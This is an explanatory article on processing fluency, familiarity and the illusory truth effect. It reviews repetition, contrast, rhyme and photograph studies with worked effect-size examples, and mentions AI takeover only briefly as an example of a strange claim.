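# Processing fluency, familiarity and the judgment that a claim is plausible

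## What fluency, familiarity and plausibility are

People judge a claim partly by how easily they can take it in. Statements they have met before, or can read and explain without effort, tend to seem truer than unfamiliar or difficult ones, whether or not they are true. This affects how much weight to give the immediate feeling that an unfamiliar claim is absurd. It matters most for claims that are both strange and important, such as AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. Someone who dismisses this claim on first hearing may have noticed a real defect in it, or may only have noticed that it is strange.

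In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between most of the experiences and judgments this section describes. Psychologists separate them because studying one in an experiment may not teach us much about the others.

### Ease of perceiving and ease of understanding

Processing fluency is the ease a person experiences in perceiving, understanding or retrieving something, and disfluency is the lack of that ease. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, also define fluency as a subjective experience. Because experimenters cannot observe this experience in another person, some time observable behavior, such as reading a word aloud. Others change the material, for example by printing it in stronger contrast, and assume that the experience changes with it.

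Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing something. Black letters on white paper, for example, are easier to see than pale grey ones. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what something means. Reber and Unkelbach illustrate it with the word "trail", which readers expect at the end of "The hikers got lost when they lost the trail" but not at the end of "He helped the company build a new trail", though the letters are equally legible in both sentences. An insurance policy in large, clean type is easy to see but hard to understand.

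People are not good at telling why something feels easy to process. According to Reber and Unkelbach, they seem unable to distinguish ease that comes from having encountered something before from ease that comes from its appearance. A reader who finds a claim difficult may therefore be unable to tell reliably, by introspection, whether the difficulty comes from the print, the wording, the novelty of the idea or the idea itself.

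### Familiarity, recognition and liking

Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, and it can occur without any memory of where or when. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* retells the usual illustration, from the psychologist George Mandler, in which someone sees the town butcher on a bus, feels sure of knowing him, and cannot place him. If they then remember seeing him at the shop counter, they have moved from familiarity to recollection, which *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* describes as the conscious remembering of specific details of an episode.

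Fluency can produce a feeling of familiarity, but the two are not the same. A traveller can easily read a clearly lettered sign in a foreign airport without feeling that they have seen it before. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1998 experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which participants read ordinary words, invented words that are easy to pronounce (HENSION) and invented words that are hard to pronounce (STOFWUS). Participants then saw old and new items of each kind and said which ones they had already seen. Ordinary words were the easiest to process, but participants most often mistook new items for old ones when the items were easy invented words. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that ease feels like familiarity when it is surprising, and people expect ordinary words to be easy.

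Conscious recognition is knowing that one has met a particular thing before, as when a reader thinks "I saw that figure in last week's paper". People can reason from recognition, well or badly. Reber and Unkelbach describe people who recall hearing a statement and conclude that it must be true. But Reber and Unkelbach also report that repeated statements seem truer to participants who don't recognise them, and take these participants to be relying on ease of processing alone.

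Repeated contact also makes people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. For example, a listener can come to enjoy a song simply because the radio keeps playing it. The listener likes the song more but doesn't find it more believable, since a song isn't true or false. A person can also find a rumour more credible each time they hear it without liking it any more.

### Truth ratings, plausibility, probability and belief

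Judged truth is the rating a person gives a statement on a true-false scale. Whether the statement is actually true doesn't depend on that rating. Lithium is the lightest metal even if a student rates that sentence false. Most experiments on repetition measure judged truth, and it is easy to read too much into the ratings.

Plausibility is how well a claim seems to fit what a person knows and can explain, judged without checking. Researchers who study repetition usually use plausibility to choose their statements and don't ask participants to rate it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used 100 trivia statements. They adapted 66 from a set that people in earlier research had found little known but plausible. They judged the plausibility of the other 34 themselves, including one that said the zipper was invented in Norway.

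Stated probabilities have to obey arithmetic. Suppose one forecast is that a bridge will close this winter, and another is that a storm will damage the bridge and the authorities will then close it. The second forecast may well seem more plausible because it includes a cause, but it cannot be more probable, since the bridge closes in every winter in which it comes true. Ratings on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" do not have to follow any such rule.

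Belief is also different. A person who believes a claim thinks it is true and is prepared to rely on it. A student can rate the zipper statement 5 out of 7 and still refuse to bet on it or repeat it to a friend.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and excluded any that asked whether participants agreed with or believed the statements but not whether the statements were true. Of the 366 effects, 269 came from scales with numbered options, 91 from a choice between two answers such as true and false, and only 6 from a slider running from 0 to 100. A half-point rise on a seven-point scale has no fixed equivalent in percentage points, and even a slider position is a probability only if participants understand it as one. These studies therefore offer little direct evidence about stated probabilities.

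### The standard experiment

The illusory truth effect, or truth by repetition, is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first reported it in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements, from fields such as politics, sports and the arts, that most college students were unlikely to know. One true statement was "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and one false statement was "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). The researchers repeated only some of the statements across sessions.

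Reber and Unkelbach say the scale ran from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), although their summary differs from the original abstract on the number of statements and sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose significantly over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false. Ratings of the other statements did not change.

The statements that were not repeated help rule out two other explanations for the rise in ratings, which are that participants became more generous with the scale or more comfortable with the task. Either change would have raised the ratings of new statements too. Repetition also gave participants no new evidence, since seeing a sentence again from the same experimenter adds nothing to the case for it. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people apparently use how often they have met a plausible statement as one criterion of its truth. They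 recorded judgments of truth but not feelings of ease, so the experiment does not show how repetition has its effect.

Most later studies have an exposure phase, in which participants first see a set of statements, and a test phase, in which they rate old and new statements mixed together. The interval between the phases ranges from none to several weeks. The exposure task also varies. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had participants sort the statements by topic, because asking about truth at that stage can make people sceptical and shrink the effect. In the first of Hassan and Barber's two experiments, participants saw each of 50 statements for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting it was. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones.

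Hassan and Barber also rotated the statements so that, across participants, each one appeared equally often as a repeated item and as a new one. Otherwise, the repeated statements could have happened to sound more convincing than the new ones, and the difference in ratings would have looked like an effect of repetition.

Such a design allows two comparisons. Researchers can compare the first and second ratings of the same statement, or they can compare old statements with new ones at the test. Ye and colleagues included only studies that allowed the second comparison, which most recent work uses. Its practical advantage is that participants don't need to rate truth during the exposure phase.

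### How to read an effect size

Some experiments use six-point scales and others use seven-point scales or yes-or-no answers, so researchers can't compare the raw difference between old and new statements across studies. They therefore report a standardised effect size, here g, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, with a correction for small samples.

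In this invented example of the calculation, five people rate repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives each person's average rating.

| Person | New statements | Repeated statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| D | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.9 |
| E | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |

Repetition has raised the average by 0.4 of a point. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of one person's figure from the group average, is 0.791 in each of the two columns of ratings. Dividing the difference by the spread gives the uncorrected effect size, d:

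d = 0.4 / 0.791 = 0.506

Small samples tend to exaggerate effects. Ye and colleagues correct for this by multiplying d by a factor J, where n is the number of participants:

J = 1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1)

With five people J is 0.8, and g comes to 0.405. With fifty people J would be 0.985 and the correction would hardly matter.

The effect size depends heavily on which measure of spread is used. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes a version for studies in which the same people give both sets of ratings. It divides by the standard deviation of the individual differences, which are in the last column of the table. That standard deviation is only 0.5, because people who rate new statements highly tend to rate repeated ones highly too, so the same ten numbers give an effect size of 0.8. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which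 version each one reports.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same field. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a figure drawn from one group is higher than a figure drawn from the other. In the invented data, the repeated average is higher in 15 of the 25 possible pairings of a repeated average with a new one. With no effect, the repeated and new averages would each be higher about equally often. Ye and colleagues' pooled estimate for the illusory truth effect is 0.37, close to the g in this example.

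The value of g does not depend on where on the scale the ratings fall. The averages in the table are 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, and 4.4, slightly on the "true" side. If the averages had been 1.6 and 2.0, with the same spread, g would have been identical, but both averages would have been on the "false" side.

### Gut rejection

A gut rejection is a quick judgment that a claim is false or absurd, made before the person has worked out a reason. It often comes with a feeling of rightness, the sense that this first answer is correct. Someone who laughs at the idea of an AI takeover and only afterwards looks for the flaw in it has made a gut rejection. So has an engineer who glances at a design for a perpetual motion machine and rejects it before finding the faulty step. The term applies whether or not the judgment is well founded. The engineer's judgment draws on years of training, while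 the other person's may come only from surprise, but both can be equally fast and feel equally certain.

Disfluency and rejection can each occur without the other. A student can struggle through a proof in unfamiliar notation without suspecting that it is wrong. Adults instantly dismiss "The moon is made of cheese", although it is short, familiar and easy to picture. Determining whether a claim's strangeness causes people to reject it therefore requires evidence, not just definitions.

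The standard experiment gives only indirect evidence about gut rejections. Hasher and colleagues picked statements that their participants would find plausible and could not check from memory, and much of the later work uses similar material. Such statements seldom provoke a gut rejection, and a rating on a seven-point scale would not distinguish an instant dismissal from a considered one. Applying the findings to a claim that strikes people as absurd requires assuming that unfamiliarity makes a startling claim seem less true in much the same way as repetition makes a bland one seem more true.

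## How much repetition raises judged truth

Seeing a statement once beforehand raises its judged truth by a modest amount on average. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. They used 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with a total of 31,184 participants. The estimate applies to a single earlier exposure because they excluded experiments in which participants saw a statement several times before the test phase.

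### Correcting for small studies

The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. If researchers tend to publish only significant results, the small published studies will overestimate the effect.

A funnel plot can reveal this by plotting each study's effect size on the horizontal axis against its precision on the vertical axis. Without bias, the imprecise studies at the bottom should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the precise ones at the top. In Ye and colleagues' plot, most of the imprecise studies had found significant positive effects, and few had found no effect or a negative one. A formal test confirmed the asymmetry (t = 9.77, p < 0.001).

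A funnel plot can tilt for reasons other than selective publication. Small studies may use different procedures from large ones. Part of the tilt may also be arithmetic, because the formula for the standard error, which measures a study's imprecision, gives a somewhat larger value for a larger effect at the same sample size.

To correct for the tilt, Ye and colleagues used a method called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). It fits a line that relates each study's effect to the square of its standard error:

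expected g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

The intercept b₀, here 0.37, is the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. If the slope b₁ were 6 (an invented value), the line would predict an effect of 0.43 for a study with a standard error of 0.1 and 0.61 for one with a standard error of 0.2. The correction removes the part of each prediction above 0.37.

An early draft of the meta-analysis had no such correction and, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, ruled out methods of this kind as incompatible with its statistical model. A reviewer disagreed, because PEESE is only a regression on precision, and warned that the uncorrected estimates were probably inflated. The published article uses the method but notes that it becomes less accurate when the true effects vary widely between studies, as they do here.

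Missing data are a further problem. Ye and colleagues had to fill in the standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects and the correlation between people's ratings of new and repeated statements for 282. They used the median of the values they could find. The estimate was 0.44 when they used the lowest values instead and 0.35 when they used the highest.

Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because 49% of the studies they catalogued gave neither a measure of spread nor enough information to calculate one. They argued that the studies that do report the spread may be the more careful ones, with less noisy ratings, in which case using their values for the other studies would inflate the overall effect. They concluded that no valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was possible.

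That conclusion seems too strong if the aim is only a rough estimate, since Ye and colleagues' result changed by less than 0.1 when they varied the borrowed values. But the interval from 0.30 to 0.44 is narrower than the data can support.

The catalogue also gives a reason to expect bias. Of 129 studies that reported an overall test of the effect, 124 (96%) found it. Even if the effect were real in every study, they would have needed an average 96% chance of detecting it, and estimates for psychology as a whole are below 50%. The best reassurance comes from a Registered Report on delay by Henderson and colleagues, which found a clear effect. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so a null result would not have stopped publication.

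### Earlier and other estimates

The previous meta-analysis, which Dechêne and colleagues published in 2010, covered 51 studies. It estimated the effect at 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and at 0.39 when comparing the first and second ratings of the same statement. Only the 0.50 estimate is comparable with the new figure of 0.37.

Differences in analysis and materials could account for the drop from 0.50 to 0.37, so it does not mean that people have become harder to influence. Dechêne and colleagues did not correct for small studies. They described their funnel plot as symmetrical but did not print it, and they too had to fill in missing standard deviations, for 23 of the 51 studies. Researchers have since used a wider range of materials, and some of the newer ones produce smaller effects.

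A third estimate is much higher, at g = 0.70 (interval 0.56 to 0.84). It comes from an illustrative meta-analysis on the website of the Truth Effect Database (TED), which collects individual ratings from studies with public data and currently holds 56 studies with 12,002 participants. TED's maintainers warn that studies with open data are a biased sample, and the analysis does not correct for small studies. Three quarters of the database's truth-rating sessions took place on the same day as the exposure phase. The estimate from Ye and colleagues is the better guide to the average, but TED is more useful for questions that require individual ratings.

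### What an effect of 0.37 means

If ratings of repeated and new statements follow normal distributions with the same spread, the chance that a random repeated rating is higher than a random new one is

Φ(0.37 / √2) = Φ(0.262) ≈ 0.60

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The repeated statement would get the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference. In many experiments the spread is that of participants' averages over a set of statements. Ratings of single statements vary more than averages do, so for one person judging two particular statements the chance would be nearer to 50%.

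In experiments that asked for a true-or-false answer, TED's statistical model implies that a typical participant calls a typical new statement true about 50% of the time and a repeated one about 65%. On graded scales, the average rise is 8% of the scale, or about half a point out of seven. Both increases are probably somewhat overestimated, for the same reasons as the database's overall estimate.

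These numbers come from statements on which most participants had no firm view. Half a point can lead someone who is unsure to judge a statement true. A claim that someone rates 1 or 2 out of 7 would still be judged false, even if repetition raised its rating just as much.

### Why studies disagree

The effect varies widely around the average. Ye and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them, which gives a total standard deviation of about 0.45, larger than the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.5 and 1.25, and roughly one in five is zero or negative. Some of the negative effects come from conditions in which the experimenters had marked statements as false.

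Part of this variation may come from how researchers standardise effects. The same half-point rise gives a larger g when ratings cluster tightly than when they are spread out, and Ye and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with more dispersed ratings.

They then tested whether features of the studies, such as the material and the delay, could account for the differences in results. Together, the features explained about 37% of the variance between studies, leaving most of it unexplained. Accounting for them reduces the standard deviation between studies from about 0.36 to about 0.29.

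The table gives their estimates for some of these features.

| Feature | Group | Number of effects | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Standard statements | 309 | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) |
| | News headlines | 43 | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 12 | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.73) |
| Actual truth | True | 83 | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.56) |
| | False | 81 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.42) |
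| | Neither | 12 | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.49) |
| Wording at test | Same words | 350 | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.44) |
| | Same gist, other words | 16 | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91) |
| Delay before test | None | 135 | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| | Same day | 138 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| | Up to a week | 47 | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.50) |
| | More than a week | 41 | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) |

The comparison in each row doesn't control for the other features, so two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the label. Ye and colleagues checked each difference in a second analysis that held the other features constant.

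The difference between standard statements and headlines remained significant in that check, but only narrowly (p = 0.038). With g at 0.17, a repeated headline would be rated truer than a new one about 55% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Researchers often take headlines from real and fake news without selecting uncertain ones, so participants can judge them on more than familiarity. The look of a social media post may also make readers more wary. Either way, the results for trivia probably overstate how much one repetition raises the judged truth of a news item.

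The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true and false statements. Because repetition raises the truth ratings of both, it does little to help people tell them apart.

Repeating a claim word for word and paraphrasing it did not reliably differ in their effect on judged truth. The high figure for paraphrases comes from only 16 effects and has a wide interval, so it is weak evidence that rewording strengthens the effect, but it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on exact wording. This matters outside the laboratory, where people usually meet a claim in different words each time.

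### More than one repetition

Hassan and Barber varied how many times participants saw each statement in the first session. The number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in their first experiment and 1, 9, 18 or 27 in the second. A week later, participants rated the truth of the statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
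| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In both experiments, the first exposure produced about half of the total rise in judged truth. In the second experiment, it raised the average rating by 0.62, and the next 26 exposures together added another 0.61. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, each exposure adds less than the one before, but the rise never stops. The ratings for 9, 18 and 27 exposures did not differ significantly, so it is unclear from their data whether the rise stops in practice.

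About 150 people signed up for each experiment, but dropouts and failed attention checks left only 51 and 57 in the analysis. The first session lasted about an hour, and in the second experiment it consisted of 440 presentations of trivia, which is not how people normally encounter claims.

Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, tested the same question in people's daily lives. They sent 435 American participants five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a trivia statement, and asked how interesting each statement was. On day 16 the participants rated statements for truth in an online survey, again on a six-point scale. By then they had seen each of ten key statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the survey itself. Five of the ten were true and five false.

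A logarithmic curve again fitted best. Each doubling of the number of views raised the rating by about 0.25 points. (The article describes this as the rise per unit of the natural logarithm, but its model codes each doubling as one unit.) The four doublings from 1 view to 16 therefore raised the rating by about one point in total.

Repetition raised ratings by the same amount for true and false statements. Participants rated true statements about 0.93 points higher on average, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The study used only five statements of each kind, so the size of that gap depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Fifteen text messages repeating a false statement were enough to close the gap. The model's estimated rating was 4.4 for a false statement that participants had seen 16 times and 4.3 for a true one they were seeing for the first time.

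Fazio and colleagues sent participants some statements on consecutive days just before the survey and spread others over the two weeks. They found no difference in judged truth between the two schedules. However, participants had seen the consecutive-day statements more recently, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing.

Fazio and colleagues then used simulations to explore how memory might produce this curve. In the first, the simulated person stores a partial copy of a statement at each encounter, keeping about 60% of its features. At the test, the statement's familiarity depends on how many stored copies resemble it and how closely. The more its familiarity exceeds that of the statements rated before it, the higher its truth rating. Each extra copy adds about as much as the last, so this simulation did not reproduce the flattening curve. A second simulation did, after the researchers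 assumed that people store less of a statement the more familiar it already is, perhaps because they stop paying attention. They note that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Repetition can also work against a speaker. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview up to seven times. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also led readers to notice an attempt to persuade them and to trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief. Text messages from a psychologist and statements in a rating task give people little reason to be suspicious in this way.

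### How long the effect lasts

The older evidence suggested that delay hardly mattered. Dechêne and colleagues found effects of 0.49 for tests on the same day, 0.44 within a week and 0.49 after longer delays. The newer estimates in the table above also show no steady pattern. But almost all of these comparisons are between different studies, which also differed in their statements, tasks and participants. Experiments that compared delays directly had given conflicting results. One found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, and another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

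Henderson and colleagues followed 567 British participants for a month. The participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. They then rated the truth of 16 of those statements and 16 new ones on a seven-point scale. After a day, a week and a month, they rated a different 16 from the original list and 16 more new ones.

| Delay | Repeated | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
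| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

More than 40% of the effect had disappeared by the next day, and about a fifth was left after a month. The remaining 0.14 points were statistically reliable, but a difference that small would seldom change anyone's mind.

Everyone took the tests in the same order, which is a weakness of the design. By the fourth session, participants had already rated 96 statements, and this practice might have made them rely less on familiarity. The ratings of new statements stayed almost constant, which at least rules out a general change in how participants used the scale. This study is better evidence about delay than comparisons across studies are, because it held the people and the procedure fixed.

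The advantage fades quickly for a claim that someone has heard only once. The text-message study by Fazio and colleagues found a different pattern for claims that people saw repeatedly, but it tested participants within about three days of the last message. Neither that study nor Hassan and Barber's measured how fast the effect of many repetitions wears off.

### Differences between people

Most people show the effect, though its size varies. In the month-long study, 85% of participants gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones across all the sessions they completed. When each session is analyzed separately, the share fell from 75% in the first to 61% after a month. Chance alone would produce a share of about 50%.

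Raw counts of this kind mix real differences between people with random variation in their answers. The models in TED separate the two. On graded scales, repetition raises ratings by an average of 8% of the scale. This effect has a standard deviation of 10% of the scale between people, 7% between experiments and 3% between statements. If people's true effects follow a normal distribution, about one person in five is unaffected by repetition or rates repeated statements lower. The proportion is almost the same for true-or-false scales.

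The size of the effect therefore depends more on who is judging than on which trivia statement they are judging. It is less clear why some people are more susceptible. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which cognitive ability made little difference. In the month-long study, participants who sorted the statements more accurately at the start, and so had presumably paid more attention, were no less susceptible. Age was unrelated to the overall size of the effect, although the effect seemed to fade faster in older participants.

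These are differences in how people responded in particular experiments. To call susceptibility a stable trait, researchers would need to show that the same people respond strongly on separate occasions and with different material.

### Who and what the experiments covered

The systematic map by Henderson and colleagues covers 181 studies from 93 articles and theses, found in searches up to early 2020. Three quarters of the studies used trivia, and more than half tested students. All the published studies came from 12 Western countries, nearly half of them from the United States. Ye and colleagues' later search added only two articles from elsewhere, one from Asia and one from South America, so how strongly repetition affects people in the rest of the world is largely unknown.

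In most of the catalogued studies, participants took the test in the same session as the exposure, and only 12 tests took place more than a month later. In 85% of the studies, participants saw each statement just once before the test. Researchers have therefore mostly measured the effect of one recent exposure, whereas people tend to encounter publicly debated claims many times over months or years.

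Only 15 of the 93 articles included a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan was recorded in advance, and just three reported a replication of someone else's experiment. Without preregistration, researchers had more room to choose their analyses after seeing the data, particularly as the studies used 19 different measures of truth. Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of their 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the others were not preregistered. The effects in those 43 did not differ significantly from those in the rest, so lax methods are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

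The choice of statements limits the findings more seriously. The month-long study, for example, used only statements that people in a pilot test had rated close to the middle of the scale. Participants also had no stake in claims such as that a polo match has periods of seven and a half minutes. Henderson and colleagues found few studies of claims about politics or health and called for more research on deeply held beliefs, such as those about climate change.

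## Ease without repetition: contrast, rhyme, pictures and names

Repetition makes a statement easier to process but also leaves people with a memory of it, so experiments on repetition can't show whether ease alone makes a claim seem truer. To test this, researchers take statements that participants haven't seen before and make some of them easier to read, hear or picture. The best-tested of these changes have small effects on judged truth, and the effects of some others have not replicated.

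### Print contrast

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white computer screen. Sixteen were about well-known cities and sixteen about obscure ones, and half of the statements about obscure cities were false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to see against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Participants judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance level.

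Participants thus seem to have guessed at statements in the paler colours, while clear print made them lean towards "true". If so, disfluency removed a reason to accept a statement but gave no reason to reject it. But the experiment had no neutral colour for comparison, and people may lean towards "true" by default, in which case the pale print did lower their ratings.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied contrast and repetition in the same experiment. They first showed 264 online participants 28 trivia statements in black on white and asked how interesting each one was. The participants then saw 56 statements. Half were new, and half were paraphrases that repeated the content of the earlier statements but not their look. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver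 went to in his journeys".

The researchers picked text colours at random and then chose backgrounds to give either high or low contrast, so that no particular colour was consistently easier to read. They measured contrast with the ratio that web designers use to check legibility, which is 1 for identical colours and 21 for black on white. The ratio was below 1.5 for low-contrast statements and above 4.5 for high-contrast ones. Half of the participants rated truth on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how pretty or ugly each statement looked.

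In a second experiment, 102 participants made both kinds of judgment. Each statement stayed on the screen for five seconds. Participants learned which judgment to make only after the statement disappeared, so they had to attend to both its content and its appearance. The table shows how much each change raised the average rating.

| Change | Truth, experiment 1 | Truth, experiment 2 | Beauty, experiment 1 | Beauty, experiment 2 |
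|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instead of new content | 0.43 | 0.82 | No reliable effect | 0.16 |
| High instead of low contrast | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Contrast reliably raised judged truth in both experiments, but only by about a quarter as much as repetition did. The test statistics imply effect sizes of about 0.25 and 0.40 for contrast, and 0.54 and 1.03 for repetition. These effect sizes are the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' differences.

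A 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke suggested that clear print makes a statement seem truer mainly when it comes as a surprise, after several statements in faint print. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested this in two online studies, one of them preregistered, and found no effect. Psychologists call ease judged against expectations or surrounding items relative fluency, and Wänke and Hansen (2015) have reviewed the research on it.

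Aktepe and Heck varied how many faint or clear statements appeared in a row before the contrast switched. In one condition they also added a colour calibration step, since colours can look different on different screens. Neither the contrast nor the unexpected switch affected judged truth. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so contrast affected processing. After combining their results with the published experiments, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

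The online setting can't explain the failure, because Vogel and colleagues also tested people online and found an effect. Faster reading also doesn't guarantee that participants felt the difference in ease that is supposed to influence their judgment. At best, contrast has a small, inconsistent effect on judged truth.

### Why repetition has a larger effect than contrast

Vogel and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that people can tell ease of seeing from ease of understanding and rely on whichever is more relevant to the judgment. People would then rely more on ease of understanding when judging whether a statement is true, because truth depends on content, and more on ease of seeing when judging its beauty, because that depends on how the statement looks.

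Some support comes from Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*. In a training phase, they paired false statements with high contrast and true ones with low contrast, so that participants learned to distrust clear print. The test statements varied in both contrast and repetition. Participants applied the new rule to contrast but still judged repeated statements truer than new ones. If all ease felt the same to them, they should have applied the rule to repetition too.

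A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, to the conclusion that conceptual ease influences judged truth more than perceptual ease does. The reviewer accepted that contrast has a smaller effect than repetition, but pointed out that nobody had matched the two for how much easier they make a statement feel. Without such matching, the results apply only to the particular changes in contrast and repetition that the experimenters made.

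An invented example shows why repetition and contrast should be matched on felt ease before their effects on judged truth are compared. Suppose participants rate how easy each statement feels on a ten-point scale. Repetition raises felt ease by 2 points and judged truth by 0.4, while contrast raises felt ease by 0.5 points and judged truth by 0.1. Repetition has four times the effect on judged truth, but in both cases judged truth rises by 0.2 for each point of ease. A fair comparison would adjust the contrast until it raised felt ease as much as repetition did, then compare the truth ratings.

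In Vogel and colleagues' experiments, contrast affected beauty ratings far more than repetition did, so it can't simply have been too weak to notice. But grey letters on a grey background may look ugly for reasons other than being hard to read, so the beauty ratings don't measure felt ease. Repetition may also raise judged truth partly through memory of the content. The experiments show that contrast and repetition influence different judgments, but they don't establish that two kinds of ease are responsible.

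### Rhyme

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) rewrote unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms to remove the rhyme but keep the meaning. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Woes unite enemies". Participants found the two versions equally comprehensible but rated the rhyming ones as more accurate.

A second article, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), reports the same pattern with aphorisms such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals". Each participant saw only one version of a saying and rated how accurately it described human behaviour. On average, the rhyming original received higher ratings than a version ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers told participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, so people can discount at least part of rhyme's influence once someone points it out.

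It is less certain that ease produces the effect. If both versions are equally comprehensible, the rhyme must help in some other way, perhaps by making the words easier to say or the ending easier to anticipate. Readers may also find rhyme attractive. Removing a rhyme can damage a sentence in other ways too. For example, replacing "reveals" with "unmasks" removes the usual opposite of "conceals".

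The finding rests mainly on the original researchers' own experiments. Consistent with it, Filkuková and Klempe reported in 2013 that people found rhyming advertising slogans more persuasive and trustworthy than slogans without rhyme. But advertisements are a poor substitute for factual statements, and even an aphorism about drink is too imprecise to be strictly true or false.

### Photographs

A photograph can make a claim seem truer even when the photograph provides no evidence for it. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015), with several co-authors, asked people to quickly judge trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People accepted this claim more often when it appeared beside a picture of macadamia nuts, though the picture shows nothing about evolution. The researchers call this effect "truthiness".

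In an earlier study, from 2012, Newman and other colleagues asked some participants to judge whether a celebrity was alive and others to judge whether the same celebrity was dead. For little-known celebrities, a photograph of the person at work made participants more likely to accept either claim. If they had treated the photograph as evidence that the person was alive, it should have made them less likely to accept the claim that the person was dead.

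This group has found the effect in several experiments. In the 2015 article, photographs raised judged truth when participants saw some claims with related pictures and others without. When each participant saw only claims with related pictures, or only claims without pictures, the two groups did not differ. The influence of a picture therefore seems to depend on contrast with the other claims a person has just judged.

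In *The photo-truthiness effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) gives the usual explanation that a related image makes a claim easier to process and brings related ideas to mind. These are two different processes. Someone who sees a photograph of macadamia nuts may recall that they are hard and round, like peach stones, and take this as evidence for the claim. The picture has then given them a reason to believe the claim, although a poor one, as well as making the sentence easier to read. Photographs are therefore weaker evidence than print contrast that ease alone makes a claim seem plausible.

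### Names and accents

Song and Schwarz reported in 2009 that people rated invented food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. For example, "Hnegripitrom" seemed more dangerous than "Magnalroxate". Song and Schwarz proposed that a difficult name makes a substance seem unfamiliar, and that people expect unfamiliar things to be risky.

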